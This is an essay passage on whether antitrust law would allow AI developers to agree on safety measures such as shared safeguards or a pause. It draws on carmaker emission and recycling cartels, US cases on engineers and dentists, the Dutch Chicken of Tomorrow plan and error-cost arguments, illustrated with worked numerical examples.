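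Suppose a model does 600 of harm once it exists, however many units the developers sell. Competition then leaves society with 1,200 and a cartel leaves it with 750, so cutting sales only makes things worse. An agreement not to build the model would prevent the harm, but it would also give up the 1,800 of surplus. If the harm were 2,000, not building it would be the better choice. A judge who wanted to count external harm would therefore need to know whether an agreement limits sales, the number of models or what the models can do. (Averages also say little about a small chance of a catastrophe.)

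Some sales even reduce harm to people outside the market. When maintainers of widely used software buy access to a model and use it to find and fix flaws, everyone who relies on that software benefits. A cartel that prices those maintainers out of the market harms both buyers and outsiders.

### The American case on pollution controls

Carmakers have fought several antitrust cases over technology that mainly protects people other than the buyer. Time's *Autos* reported that exhaust fumes caused about 60% of American air pollution in the late 1960s, and that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on reducing them. In a 1969 suit, the Justice Department accused the carmakers of using that cooperation to hold the technology back, beginning as early as 1953.

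The suit also accused the carmakers of agreeing not to compete in buying patents from outsiders, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounts in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). They had licensed their pollution patents to each other since 1955. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it also keeps any company from getting ahead of the others by inventing something. The government's theory did not require cars to have become more expensive, and a car without the equipment was probably cheaper.

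A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The carmakers accepted a court order after eight months of negotiation, and they paid no fine because the government had asked only for an order to stop. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the original order barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

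The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed this for a final five years. Carmakers could file joint statements with regulators, but they could not agree to withhold individual ones. This matters for AI because a regulator often learns what is possible from the one company that says it can do better. The order also let the carmakers do joint research, as long as they did not agree to delay installing what they found.

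The people who breathed the smog got little from the case. New York, Los Angeles County and many other governments asked to join it, mostly to seek triple damages, but the court refused because they would have delayed the settlement. A group of states then complained to the U.S. Supreme Court of harm to the "health and welfare of their citizens," but the Court left them to sue in lower courts. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that farmers could not recover triple damages for crops that smog had ruined. A judge in the related private suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, objected to a claim brought "through the guise of an antitrust violation." The plaintiffs in that dispute had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, which made it easier to dismiss their case as an environmental complaint.

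### The European cases on exhaust and recycling

Diesel cars can clean their exhaust of nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting more AdBlue removes more of these oxides, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) explains that Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW coordinated the size of their tanks and the distance between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. Each company could then be fairly sure that the others' cars would not clean their exhaust much more thoroughly than the law required.

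Volkswagen had to pay nearly €500 million and BMW nearly €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler would have owed about €727 million if it had not reported the cartel. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in full in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, all three got a 20% reduction because this was the first cartel decision based solely on a limit to technical development.

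The European treaty expressly forbids companies to agree on such limits. The Commission classified the agreement as a restriction "by object," meaning harmful by its nature. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) points out that the Commission therefore didn't have to show that anyone had carried out the agreement. The Commission also didn't decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits, and the infringement didn't depend on how much air pollution had increased.

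The Commission told the carmakers which of their other joint work it would not object to. They could develop shared software for controlling the dose of AdBlue, since each company tuned it separately for its own cars. They could agree on a standard filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. They could also set minimum quality requirements for parts, as long as each company remained free to demand more. AI developers could likewise share testing tools and minimum standards, as long as each stays free to be safer. An agreement on how much computing to spend on checking a model's answers would be closer to an agreement on tank sizes.

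The 2025 decisions on recycling concern what carmakers told their customers. *Car industry settles competition law case*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the ELV Charta, in which manufacturers agreed not to advertise that more than the legal minimum of 85% of a car could be recycled, even if the true figure was higher. They wanted to "avoid a competitive race." All except Renault also agreed not to tell customers how much recycled material their cars contained, and some of the companies agreed not to pay the businesses that recycled their customers' old cars.

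Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel* reports that, according to the European Commission, the cartel aimed to keep customers from considering recycling when they chose a car. That would reduce the pressure on manufacturers to do more than the law required.

| Case | When the conduct took place | Penalty | Competition the companies gave up |
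|---|---|---|---|
| US, pollution controls | From 1953, as alleged | Court order | Developing and installing the equipment |
| EU, exhaust cleaning | 2009–2014 | €875 million | Cleaning better than the law required |
| EU, vehicle recycling | 2002–2017 | About €458 million | Advertising recyclability, and paying recyclers |
| UK, vehicle recycling | 2002–2018 | About £78 million | The same |

Renault protested that the recycling practices "do not financially harm consumers," as quoted in Parkers' *Car makers fined for scrap cartel*. Renault may be right, since the British authority made no finding of any effect on customers. As in the exhaust case, the authorities only had to show what the agreement was for.

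The carmakers may not have noticed when they broke the law, even though they had trained their staff in competition law. According to Bird & Bird's *EU*, a law firm's analysis of the recycling case, they had lobbied together legally over the recycling rules, and at some point their discussions spread to commercial strategy. AI developers who meet regularly to discuss safety run a similar risk.

### Agreements that change the rules of competition

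Lande and Marvel sort harmful agreements between competitors into three types. In the first, the companies fix prices, output or who sells to whom. In the second, they handicap companies outside the agreement. In the third, which earlier writers had largely overlooked, they still compete with each other but change the rules under which they do so.

Their best example is a group of Detroit car dealers who agreed in 1973 to close on Saturdays and shorten their evening hours. Each dealer still bargained separately with every customer, so fixing prices would hardly have been practical. But the shorter hours gave customers less time to visit several dealers and play them off against each other, and letters from the dealers showed that they expected to benefit from this.

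Bork had discussed almost the same case in his book. He saw no difference between dealers who agree to close on Sundays and dealers who agree to add $200 to the price of each car. The Sunday agreement restricts "the provision of convenience of shopping," and the price agreement restricts the number of cars sold. Lande and Marvel disagree. The $200 goes to the dealers, but shorter hours only lower their costs, and competition would normally force them to pass that saving on to customers. If the dealers had only wanted to cut costs, they could have closed on Wednesdays. The agreement was profitable because it made comparing prices harder.

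Bork would prohibit the agreement on either explanation. His list also covers the carmakers' agreements, since none of them was necessary to any legitimate joint work. Lande and Marvel classify agreements to delay innovation or change a product's characteristics with ordinary price fixing, so the pollution and AdBlue cases belong in that category. The agreement to stay silent about recycling belongs in the same category as the Detroit dealers' agreement, because it kept customers from comparing cars.

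AI developers would be changing the rules in this way if they agreed not to publish their scores on a safety test, or not to mention each other's accidents in advertising. An American court might not condemn such an agreement quickly. In *California Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to strike down an association's limits on dentists' advertising without a closer look, partly because patients have trouble checking what dentists claim. The FTC then lost the case. Customers would find claims about AI safety at least as hard to check as a dentist's claim to be gentle, so developers could argue that withholding scores keeps misleading ones out of the market. Lande and Marvel think such limits are far more likely to harm competition than help it, and the recycling case supports their view, because the carmakers were suppressing figures that could have been accurate.

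Their third type covers harm to buyers who can't judge what they are getting. It doesn't cover harm to bystanders, because in all three types the companies profit at the expense of the people they trade with.

### Whether competition over quality protects outsiders

A defender of Bork can reply that the carmaker cases show that his rule works. Nobody had to measure pollution to stop an agreement that caused it. If each company must decide alone how clean its cars should be, one of them may make cleaner cars to attract customers, and then everyone breathes better air. The same rule would stop AI developers from agreeing to neglect safety.

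This works as long as buyers want the protection enough to pay for it. Suppose the safeguard costs 5 per unit and buyers value it at *v* per unit. If *v* is 6, dropping it lowers sales to 59 units and surplus to 1,740.5, so an agreement to drop it fails Bork's test. If *v* is 2, dropping it raises sales to 63 units and surplus to 1,984.5, so the agreement passes. At 10 per unit, outsiders lose 630, which leaves society with 1,354.5 instead of 1,800. The agreement passes whenever *v* is below 5, even if outsiders would lose 1,000 per unit instead of 10.

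For some AI risks, buyers probably value the safeguard enough. A bank wants a model that attackers can't hijack, and choosing one also protects its customers. Companies that expect lawsuits over what their agents do to strangers will pay more for careful agents. But buyers are less likely to value a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Most notice it only when it refuses them by mistake, and the few who want such help would pay to be rid of it. For that filter *v* may be negative, in which case competition pushes developers to weaken it. Banning agreements still lets each developer keep the filter but gives it no commercial reason to do so.

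A defender of Bork's test may answer that judges should consider only competition and leave harm to outsiders to regulators. That division was reasonable for the European carmakers, because the law already limited emissions and required recycling, and their agreements were about doing better than the law required. The law sets no such minimum for many AI risks.

A better reply comes from the American pollution case. If companies are barred from agreeing to hold back a safeguard or keep quiet about it, one of them may develop it and show regulators that it is affordable. Regulators can then require it of every company. So Bork's rule can help outsiders even if no buyer cares about them, but only if a regulator is paying attention.

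### The secret agreement to drop a safeguard

Either developer in this sample agreement could remove the unpopular check alone, but it would then stand out after an accident. That is why each needs the other's promise. If both remove the check, each can say that it followed industry practice, and neither will tell a regulator that the check was cheap.

Bork's rule prohibits the agreement as a naked restraint. The agreement might pass his consumer-welfare test, because in the example surplus rises by 312.5 when the safeguard is removed. The rule gives the right result here only because it doesn't require a judge to apply the test.

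An American court might be less strict. Developers would argue that the per se rule is meant for agreements that nearly always reduce output, while theirs lowered the price and increased sales. If the court agreed and applied the rule of reason, a plaintiff would have to show that quality fell. Customers who disliked the check would make poor witnesses and would have no losses for which to claim triple damages. A hospital that had paid for a safer model would have a much better claim, especially if the developers had kept advertising the check after removing it. Most bystanders could not sue under antitrust law at all, so the government would have to bring the case, and it would first have to learn of the secret agreement.

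Bork's rule would also prohibit the two developers from agreeing to keep the check if they cooperated on nothing else. Either developer could lawfully remove it on its own.

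## Whether safety can justify a restriction on competition

Two developers that agree to keep a costly safeguard would want to argue in court that the safeguard protects the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected similar arguments from engineers and dentists defending their own agreements. European law gives companies more room to argue that an agreement has wider benefits, but Dutch supermarkets still failed to justify a joint plan to sell only better-treated chickens.

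### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional society's code of ethics that forbade engineers to compete for work on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers.

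The society argued that engineers who won jobs with low bids would skimp on design work and endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether low bids had ever led to unsafe work, because the judge thought the answer could not affect the result. The Supreme Court agreed. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress had already decided that it is, and the Court cited Bork's 1965 article, among other sources, on this point.

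The society's defence counted against it, because the ban could improve safety only by keeping fees up. The Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." An engineer may refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a client may decide that a careful engineer is worth more than a cheap one, but the society could not make that decision for every client. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way as the society wanted, but the Court held that one buyer's preference does not entitle sellers to impose it on all the others. By the same reasoning, a government's decision to buy only thoroughly tested models does not permit developers to agree to sell no others.

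The decision left some room for safety rules. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld sales restrictions meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, provided the restrictions did not harm competition. Its example was a maker of professional hair products that stopped a wholesaler from selling them to the general public. The society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether benefits other than more competition could ever justify professional rules. Blackmun still voted against the ban because it was far too broad. It prevented even a client who gave several engineers complete information about a project from getting competing prices from them.

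### The dentists' X-rays and later cases

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar defence. Dental insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays so they could pay for the cheapest adequate treatment. A group of fewer than 100 dentists agreed not to send them. The group included nearly all the dental specialists around one Indiana town and about two-thirds of the dentists around another. The group argued that an insurer who looked only at X-rays might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed.

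The Court replied that this was the engineers' argument again, since the dentists were claiming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. It also agreed with the FTC that the dentists had no evidence of harm to patients. Insurance clerks could not reject a claim based on an X-ray; only a licensed dentist working for the insurer could recommend that. The Court did not need proof that the agreement had raised prices. AI developers who jointly withheld test results because customers might misunderstand them would face the same objection.

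The dentists also claimed that Indiana law forbade insurers' clerks to evaluate X-rays. The Court answered that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because the practice is illegal, and that an agreement in line with state policy is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. So if a state banned some dangerous use of AI, developers would still risk antitrust liability by enforcing the ban through a private agreement.

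Some later judges have been more receptive. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and MIT for agreeing to give financial aid only to students who needed it and to compare how much each would offer. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the trial judge should have considered MIT's argument that the agreement opened these universities to poorer students. The court treated this wider access as a possible improvement in the quality of education and in students' choices, so MIT did not have to argue that social benefits outweighed competition. The case then settled.

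*California Dental*, a case on dentists' advertising, also left more room for professional rules, though the advertising limits could be defended as protecting competition itself. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* points out that courts can still condemn some restraints without proof of market power. In *Alston* in 2021, the Court again rejected the argument that an agreement deserves special treatment because it serves important social purposes. Developers with a safety agreement would do better to explain how it improves competition than to argue that safety matters more than competition.

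### Why courts refuse to weigh safety

In antitrust law, Congress chose competition, and it can make exceptions, as it has for farm cooperatives and insurance. Its choice rests on a belief that competition improves everything buyers care about, including safety. AI developers might argue that this reasoning does not cover harm to people outside the market, where there is much less reason to hold that belief. But an unsafe bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court in *Professional Engineers* mentioned products that harm "the public at large" and still refused to make an exception for them.

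Another reason is that judges are badly placed to weigh safety against price. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who thinks the antitrust agencies aren't competent to do this either. But judges do something similar in accident cases. Learned Hand, whose *Alcoa* opinion Bork attacked, wrote in 1947 that a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

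If a pause would cost customers $2 billion and an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, the pause is worthwhile under Hand's formula if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A judge in an ordinary accident case can look at how often such accidents happen. AI catastrophes have no such record, and informed people's estimates of their probability differ by far more than 0.2 points. A judge could more easily assess a narrow claim, such as whether a particular safeguard stops a model from helping with a particular attack.

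Safety claims are also easy to make, and the companies making them often stand to gain. Before the Indiana dentists formed their group, one of its founders told colleagues that they were "fighting an economic war" and that "the name of the game is money." AI developers can offer better evidence, such as a failed test that an outsider can repeat. A developer that has stopped work on its own, as OpenAI did in September 2026, has also shown that it takes a danger seriously at its own expense. But a company can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer a limit that suits its business.

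The remaining reason is that other laws can deal with dangerous products. This was fairly convincing in 1978, when states registered engineers, usually requiring a degree, four years of experience and a written examination, and clients could sue over bad work. But no American statute requires a frontier developer to stop work when its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Felstead cites an estimate by METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the length would grow to about 64 times as great in the two years it might take to pass a law and put it into effect.

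Slow regulation weakens the argument for refusing the safety defence, but it does not show that developers should set the limit themselves. Nobody outside the agreement could appeal their choice. If the absence of regulation excused an agreement, developers would also have a reason to prevent regulation. A court could reduce that incentive by accepting only agreements that end once a regulator takes over, though judges would have to invent that condition.

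### Arguments for an exception

Developers could justify some safety agreements under existing law by treating safety as part of a product's quality. Suppose a safe model costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 30 and is worth 40. Half the models on offer are safe, but buyers can't tell which. They will pay at most 70, the average value, so the safe model's developer loses money and withdraws. Bork's rule already allows developers to set up a joint testing programme that identifies safe models. Buyers will then pay up to 100 for a safe model, so its developer can return to the market, and each sale creates a surplus of 20.

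This argument supports testing and certification, but not an agreement to stop selling unsafe models. Even when buyers know which models are safe, some may still want a cheaper, unsafe one. The engineers' society also said it was protecting quality, but it lost because it took that choice away from buyers.

A more ambitious argument is that the market needs safety to survive. A serious accident could lead governments to close the whole industry, or frighten customers away from every developer. A pause that reduces the next decade's output by 5% would raise expected output if it lowered the chance of losing the entire market by more than about five percentage points. This is an argument about output, so a judge can consider it without weighing safety against competition. It also resembles the reason the Court gave for letting sports teams agree on rules, although AI developers already sell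 their products without a pause.

Many industries have told judges that unrestrained competition would ruin them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1933, when it allowed 137 struggling coal producers to sell through a single agent, but courts now treat that decision as a product of the Depression. AI developers making this argument would need specific evidence that an accident was likely, and that it would close the market rather than hurt one company.

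The third argument is that catastrophic risk is different in kind. Competition corrects many mistakes after they happen, because customers leave a company that sells bad products, but it cannot correct a mistake that kills a large part of the population. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed evaluation. This is a better policy argument than either of the others, but it is harder to make in court, because the Supreme Court rejected an exception for dangerous products in *Professional Engineers* and did not say that a large enough danger would justify one. A judge who created such an exception would also have to decide how likely and how large a catastrophe must be to qualify.

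Bork would probably have rejected an exception for safety, even if he had accepted that the danger was real. His argument that judges should not choose between efficiency and other values applies even when those values are important.

### What European law can count

European companies can defend an agreement under Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union if they meet four conditions:

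1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how the conditions apply to agreements on sustainability, a term that covers reducing pollution, respecting human rights and protecting animal welfare. Companies can count what customers gain from using a better product, and what customers would willingly pay because the product is better for others. They can also count some benefits to society that customers would not pay for individually. But customers in the affected market must share in those benefits, and their share, together with their other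 gains, must make up for their losses. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. People who buy clothes in Europe may get no benefit from cleaner water in a distant cotton-growing region, though they may still be willing to pay for it.

In the earlier safeguard example, the developers' agreement to restore the safeguard cost buyers 312.5 and prevented harm of 650. If buyers would have suffered at least 48% of that harm, avoiding it makes up for the higher price. If they would have suffered only 5%, the agreement fails the test unless the harm is about 96 per unit instead of 10. An agreement that prevents a large enough catastrophe could therefore pass even if most of the potential victims were not customers. An American court applying *Professional Engineers* would probably not count the external harm at all.

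The Commission's list of sustainability goals does not mention AI safety, but the list is not exhaustive, and Article 101(3) also applies to other kinds of agreement. Under the guidelines, even an agreement across a whole industry can meet the condition about eliminating competition if the companies still compete vigorously in some important respect, such as price. Developers would have more trouble proving that a pause was indispensable and that the harm it was meant to prevent was likely. A shared testing programme, or a delay limited to one dangerous capability, would be easier to defend.

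### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013, Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed to replace ordinary supermarket chicken by 2020 with what they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The new chickens would grow more slowly, living 45 days instead of 40, and would be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers would have had few places to buy the old kind.

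ACM, the Dutch competition authority, advised the companies to change the plan but did not formally ban it. It concluded that shoppers would pay more for the new chicken than they thought the improvements were worth.

| Per kilogram of chicken fillet | ACM's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | €0.68 | A survey of shoppers |
| Environment | €0.14 | The estimated cost of the pollution avoided |
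| Public health | €0 | Farmers would cut antibiotics anyway |
| Total benefit | €0.82 | |
| Extra cost to shoppers | €1.46 | The extra cost of the whole chicken |

The survey comes from *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014). People from 1,603 households each answered 15 questions, choosing one of two kinds of chicken or neither each time. The chickens differed in price, lifespan, space and other features, so the economists could estimate how much respondents valued each feature. Respondents valued five extra days of life at about 11.5 cents per 500 grams and the extra space at about 22.5 cents, for a total of 68 cents per kilogram.

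The arithmetic is correct, but some of the assumptions are doubtful. The scheme would have added 22.2 cents to the cost of each kilogram of live chicken. The economists assigned all of this cost to the fillet, which is only 16% of a chicken's live weight. Peter van Horne, who had calculated the cost, objected to this in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*. He also said that the supermarkets might not pass the full cost on to shoppers.

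This choice could have changed the outcome. A slaughtered chicken weighs about 70% of what it did alive, so spreading the cost over the whole carcass gives roughly 33 cents per kilogram instead of €1.46. Spreading the environmental benefit the same way reduces it to about 3 cents. The scheme would then have passed if shoppers valued the better treatment at 30 cents per kilogram across the whole chicken, less than half of what they said they would pay for fillet. ACM's method is more reasonable if the other parts could not be sold for more, for example because they were exported.

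ACM also averaged the environmental benefit over 2015 to 2020, when farms would still have been cutting their emissions, but counted the full cost. By 2020 the benefit would have been about 23 cents, which would have raised the total only to 91 cents, not enough by itself to change the result.

In the survey, people were willing to pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for a kind of chicken that many others also bought. They may have felt that paying for better treatment was pointless if nobody else did. Mulder and colleagues added the same value to ordinary chicken, because many people already bought it, so the value cancelled out. But the popularity of ordinary chicken does nothing for the animals. If they had added the value only to the new chicken, its benefits would have come to €2.32 per kilogram. That figure is probably too high, since some people may have been willing to pay more simply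 because they trust popular products.

Other evidence suggests that people overstated what they would pay. They valued chicken with one star from an animal-welfare label at almost €12 per kilogram more than ordinary chicken. Shops charged only about €3 more, yet the chicken had a small market share. ACM attributed this to poor information, but people may also be more generous in a survey than in a shop. In a poll about the agreement itself, 65% of respondents supported it, according to NL Times' *Survey* (2015). An environmental group commissioned the poll, which did not require respondents to choose between chickens at different prices.

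ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, because shops already sold better-treated chicken. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* objects that this chicken was a niche product. A supermarket might willingly add a more expensive chicken but still fear losing customers if it alone stopped selling the cheap one.

ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en ‘Kip van Morgen’* (2020) found that even without the agreement, almost all the fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets met the planned standard, and much of it exceeded it. The chains had replaced ordinary chicken in 2016 and 2017. This is good evidence against the claim that only an agreement could help the chickens, but ACM admits that the supermarkets may have kept to the spirit of the plan after ACM advised against it. Approval might also have brought faster progress.

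### What a survey could show about AI risk

A similar survey could show how much a business would pay for a model that leaks less confidential information or makes fewer dangerous mistakes. It could also test whether customers would pay more for a safeguard if every developer adopted it, as under an agreement, than if only one did. To avoid the problem in the Dutch study, the survey would have to count wide adoption as a benefit only when people were adopting the safer model.

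A survey of this kind would be much less useful for catastrophic risk. Mulder and colleagues could tell people how many chickens shared a square metre. A survey about AI would have to include an estimate of how far a safeguard reduces the chance of a disaster, and experts do not agree on that. People also tend to give similar answers to very different small probabilities, so they might offer as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-a-thousand risk.

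Customers' answers would still leave out most of the harm to outsiders. ACM based its estimate for the environment on the cost of pollution rather than on the survey. An economist could likewise estimate the damage from AI-assisted attacks and how much of it a safeguard would prevent. That might work for frequent attacks on hospitals or banks, for which insurers have some data, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

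### The carmakers' deal with California

American enforcers have also investigated companies for agreeing to do more for the public than the federal government wanted. In July 2019, BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen agreed with California on a framework for cutting their cars' emissions. It was somewhat weaker than the standards set under President Obama but much stricter than the freeze the Trump administration had proposed. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation in August and closed it in February 2020 without taking action.

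The department did not publish a decision explaining how the law applied. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, had defended the investigation by arguing that popular aims do not excuse collusion. He stated the rule in *Professional Engineers* fairly, but he assumed that the carmakers had colluded.

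Each carmaker could have accepted California's terms for its own reasons, since it would know what rules to expect in a very large market and would avoid a long dispute with the state. *Noerr* also left the companies free to negotiate with California together. They would have needed protection beyond *Noerr* if they had promised each other to stay in the deal or not to sell cleaner cars than it required.

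AI developers could follow this example by each making the same safety commitment to a state. The commitments would be easiest to defend if each developer had a reason to sign whatever the others did, and if the state, not the developers, decided what counted as a breach. A commitment that took effect only when every competitor had signed would look more like an agreement among the developers, who would then have immunity only if the state authorized and actively supervised it. Even if the developers were right about the law, the carmakers' experience suggests they could still face months of investigation.

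## The cost of wrongly banning or wrongly allowing an agreement

Banning safety agreements will sometimes block a good one, while allowing them will sometimes protect a cartel, so it makes sense to ask which mistake does more harm. Lawyers call this error-cost analysis. Its best-known version in antitrust comes from *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook 1984). Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that courts should prefer the risk of allowing a harmful practice to the risk of banning a useful one. His argument supports short lists of prohibitions like Bork's.

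### Why a wrongful ban may cost more

A false positive is a decision against a practice that does no harm on balance. A false negative is a decision that lets a harmful practice continue. Suppose a fraction *p* of some kind of agreement is harmful. Let *H* be the loss from allowing a harmful one and *B* the loss from banning a useful one. Leaving aside the cost of lawyers and trials, allowing all such agreements is cheaper than banning them all when

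*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

Easterbrook had three reasons to think this usually holds. First, most cooperation between businesses is useful, so *p* is small. Second, a useful practice may lower the cost of every unit a company makes, while a monopoly does damage only through the units it stops making, so *B* can be larger than *H*. Third, a monopoly's high prices attract new companies that gradually undo it, but no similar process undoes a mistaken ban, so the practice's benefits "may be lost for good." Companies accused of using a banned practice usually deny it instead of defending it, so judges seldom hear why it might be useful.

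Suppose a harmful practice does 10 units of harm a year until new competitors end it after five years, for a total of 50. A useful practice provides only 2 units of benefit a year, but a ban on it lasts 30 years, so 60 units are lost. Allowing all such practices then does less harm than banning them all, unless more than about 55% of them are harmful.

When few agreements are harmful, courts that are usually right can still condemn more harmless agreements than harmful ones. In one of Easterbrook's examples, 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts decide 10% of cases wrongly. If 100 arrangements went to trial, courts would on average condemn 9.5 harmless ones and 4.5 harmful ones.

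### Why the argument does not help a pause

Easterbrook still wanted courts to condemn naked cartels, which "reduce output and produce nothing in return." For these agreements *p* is close to 1 and *B* is close to zero, because the companies do no joint work that a ban could stop. He wanted judges to ask first whether the companies have market power and could profit by harming consumers. If so, judges would hold a naked restraint illegal and consider further only agreements with some potential benefit.

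Among AI agreements, this reasoning favours allowing exclusive cloud deals, testers' confidentiality contracts, and limits that support a joint laboratory. It does not favour allowing a bare promise by the leading developers to stop training. The developers might answer that a pause loses them money, in which case Easterbrook would expect them to abandon it without a court's help. But a pause also saves them the cost of training, so it could be profitable, as in the earlier example of an agreement not to improve a product, where the developers gained 200 overall.

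Weighing the cost of wrongly banning an agreement against the cost of wrongly allowing it could favour letting AI developers agree to a pause. Easterbrook assumed that banning a naked restraint destroys nothing of value, so his own argument doesn't support allowing one. Supporters of a pause think that banning it could destroy a great deal of value.

### How long mistakes last

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts the method but thinks conservatives have used it with the wrong assumptions. Easterbrook wrote that cartels rarely last five years, but Baker cites a study in which 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990 had lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

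Mistaken bans can also end sooner than Easterbrook feared. In *Sylvania*, a 1977 case on dealers, the Supreme Court overruled a decision that was only ten years old. If harmful practices last eight years and mistaken bans last ten, the totals in the example become 80 and 20. Allowing everything then does less harm only if fewer than 20% of the practices are harmful, down from 55%.

In *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), Wright and Mungan defend the original argument, pointing out that the ban on minimum resale prices lasted almost a century. But Baker had noted that the ban was less strict than it looked, because from 1919 a manufacturer could announce its prices in advance and stop supplying shops that ignored them. Scholars still disagree about whether the ban was a mistake.

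Wright and Mungan add that critics of current law want to overturn decisions such as *Brooke Group* and *Twombly*, which suggests that courts are slow to correct themselves. The point is fair, but the critics think those decisions are too lenient. If the critics are right, lenient mistakes can also last for decades.

A mistaken ban can also affect every industry, whereas a mistaken acquittal under the rule of reason leaves plaintiffs free to sue other companies over the same practice. This is a good argument for the rule of reason, but not for Bork's list, because a mistaken exemption in a fixed list would affect every industry too.

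Baker's other main objection is that studies may seldom find harm from vertical agreements because the law already deters the harmful ones. An unpublished study that Baker cites tried to avoid this problem by comparing states after *Leegin*, the 2007 decision on minimum resale prices. Price changes were usually upward and sales usually fell in the 15 states most likely to follow the Court, compared with the nine most likely to keep the ban. Wright has questioned how much this proves.

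Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, also thinks it sensible to weigh mistakes, but sees growing evidence that American policy went wrong in the mid-1980s, especially on mergers. This debate is about prices and output, so it is little help in estimating the harm from a mistake over AI safety.

### One hundred safety agreements

Suppose AI developers propose 100 safety agreements. Thirty are disguised cartels, and each would do society 10 units of harm. The other 70 are sincere, and each would prevent 1 unit of harm. The numbers are made up to show how sensitive the result is to one of them.

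| | Cost of allowing all 100 | Cost of banning all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sincere agreement averts a loss of 1 | 300 | 70 |
| One sincere agreement averts a loss of 1,000 instead | 300 | 1,069 |

Banning every agreement causes a much smaller loss than the other rule in the first case and a much larger one in the second, although 99 of the agreements are the same in both. The two rules cause equal losses if the exceptional agreement averts a loss of 231.

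That figure depends on how much an agreement lowers the very small probability of a disaster, and nobody can reliably tell a reduction of one in 1,000 from a reduction of one in 10,000. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000,000. The larger reduction averts an expected loss of 1,000, and society should allow all the agreements. The smaller one averts an expected loss of only 100, and society should ban them all.

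Even a disguised cartel does an uncertain amount of harm. Carlton (2023) analyses how existing distortions in a market, such as taxes or market power, change the harm that an antitrust mistake does. External harm is another such distortion, as the earlier example of a cartel with a harmful product showed.

### Harm that new competitors cannot undo

New competitors can bring down a price, but they may not restore a safeguard that two developers have secretly agreed to drop. If customers don't value the safeguard, a new company has little reason to pay for it. If its absence leads to deaths, later competition cannot reverse them. New competitors also help little when a contract suppresses a tester's bad result, because buyers don't know they have a reason to switch. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to be stricter than Bork was about some vertical agreements, including such contracts.

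A mistaken ban on pauses can do much more harm if courts are slow to reverse it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that a pause would prevent. If courts take ten years to reverse the ban, there is about a 10% chance that the disaster happens first. If they take 96 years, as they did with the ban on minimum resale prices, the chance is about 62%. After the disaster, reversing the ban could not recover the benefits of the pause, so they would be lost for good in a more literal sense than Easterbrook intended.

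Allowing an unnecessary pause may also cause irreversible harm. If a better model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients will die waiting for it. So irreversibility doesn't by itself favour either rule, and the likelihood and size of each loss matter too.

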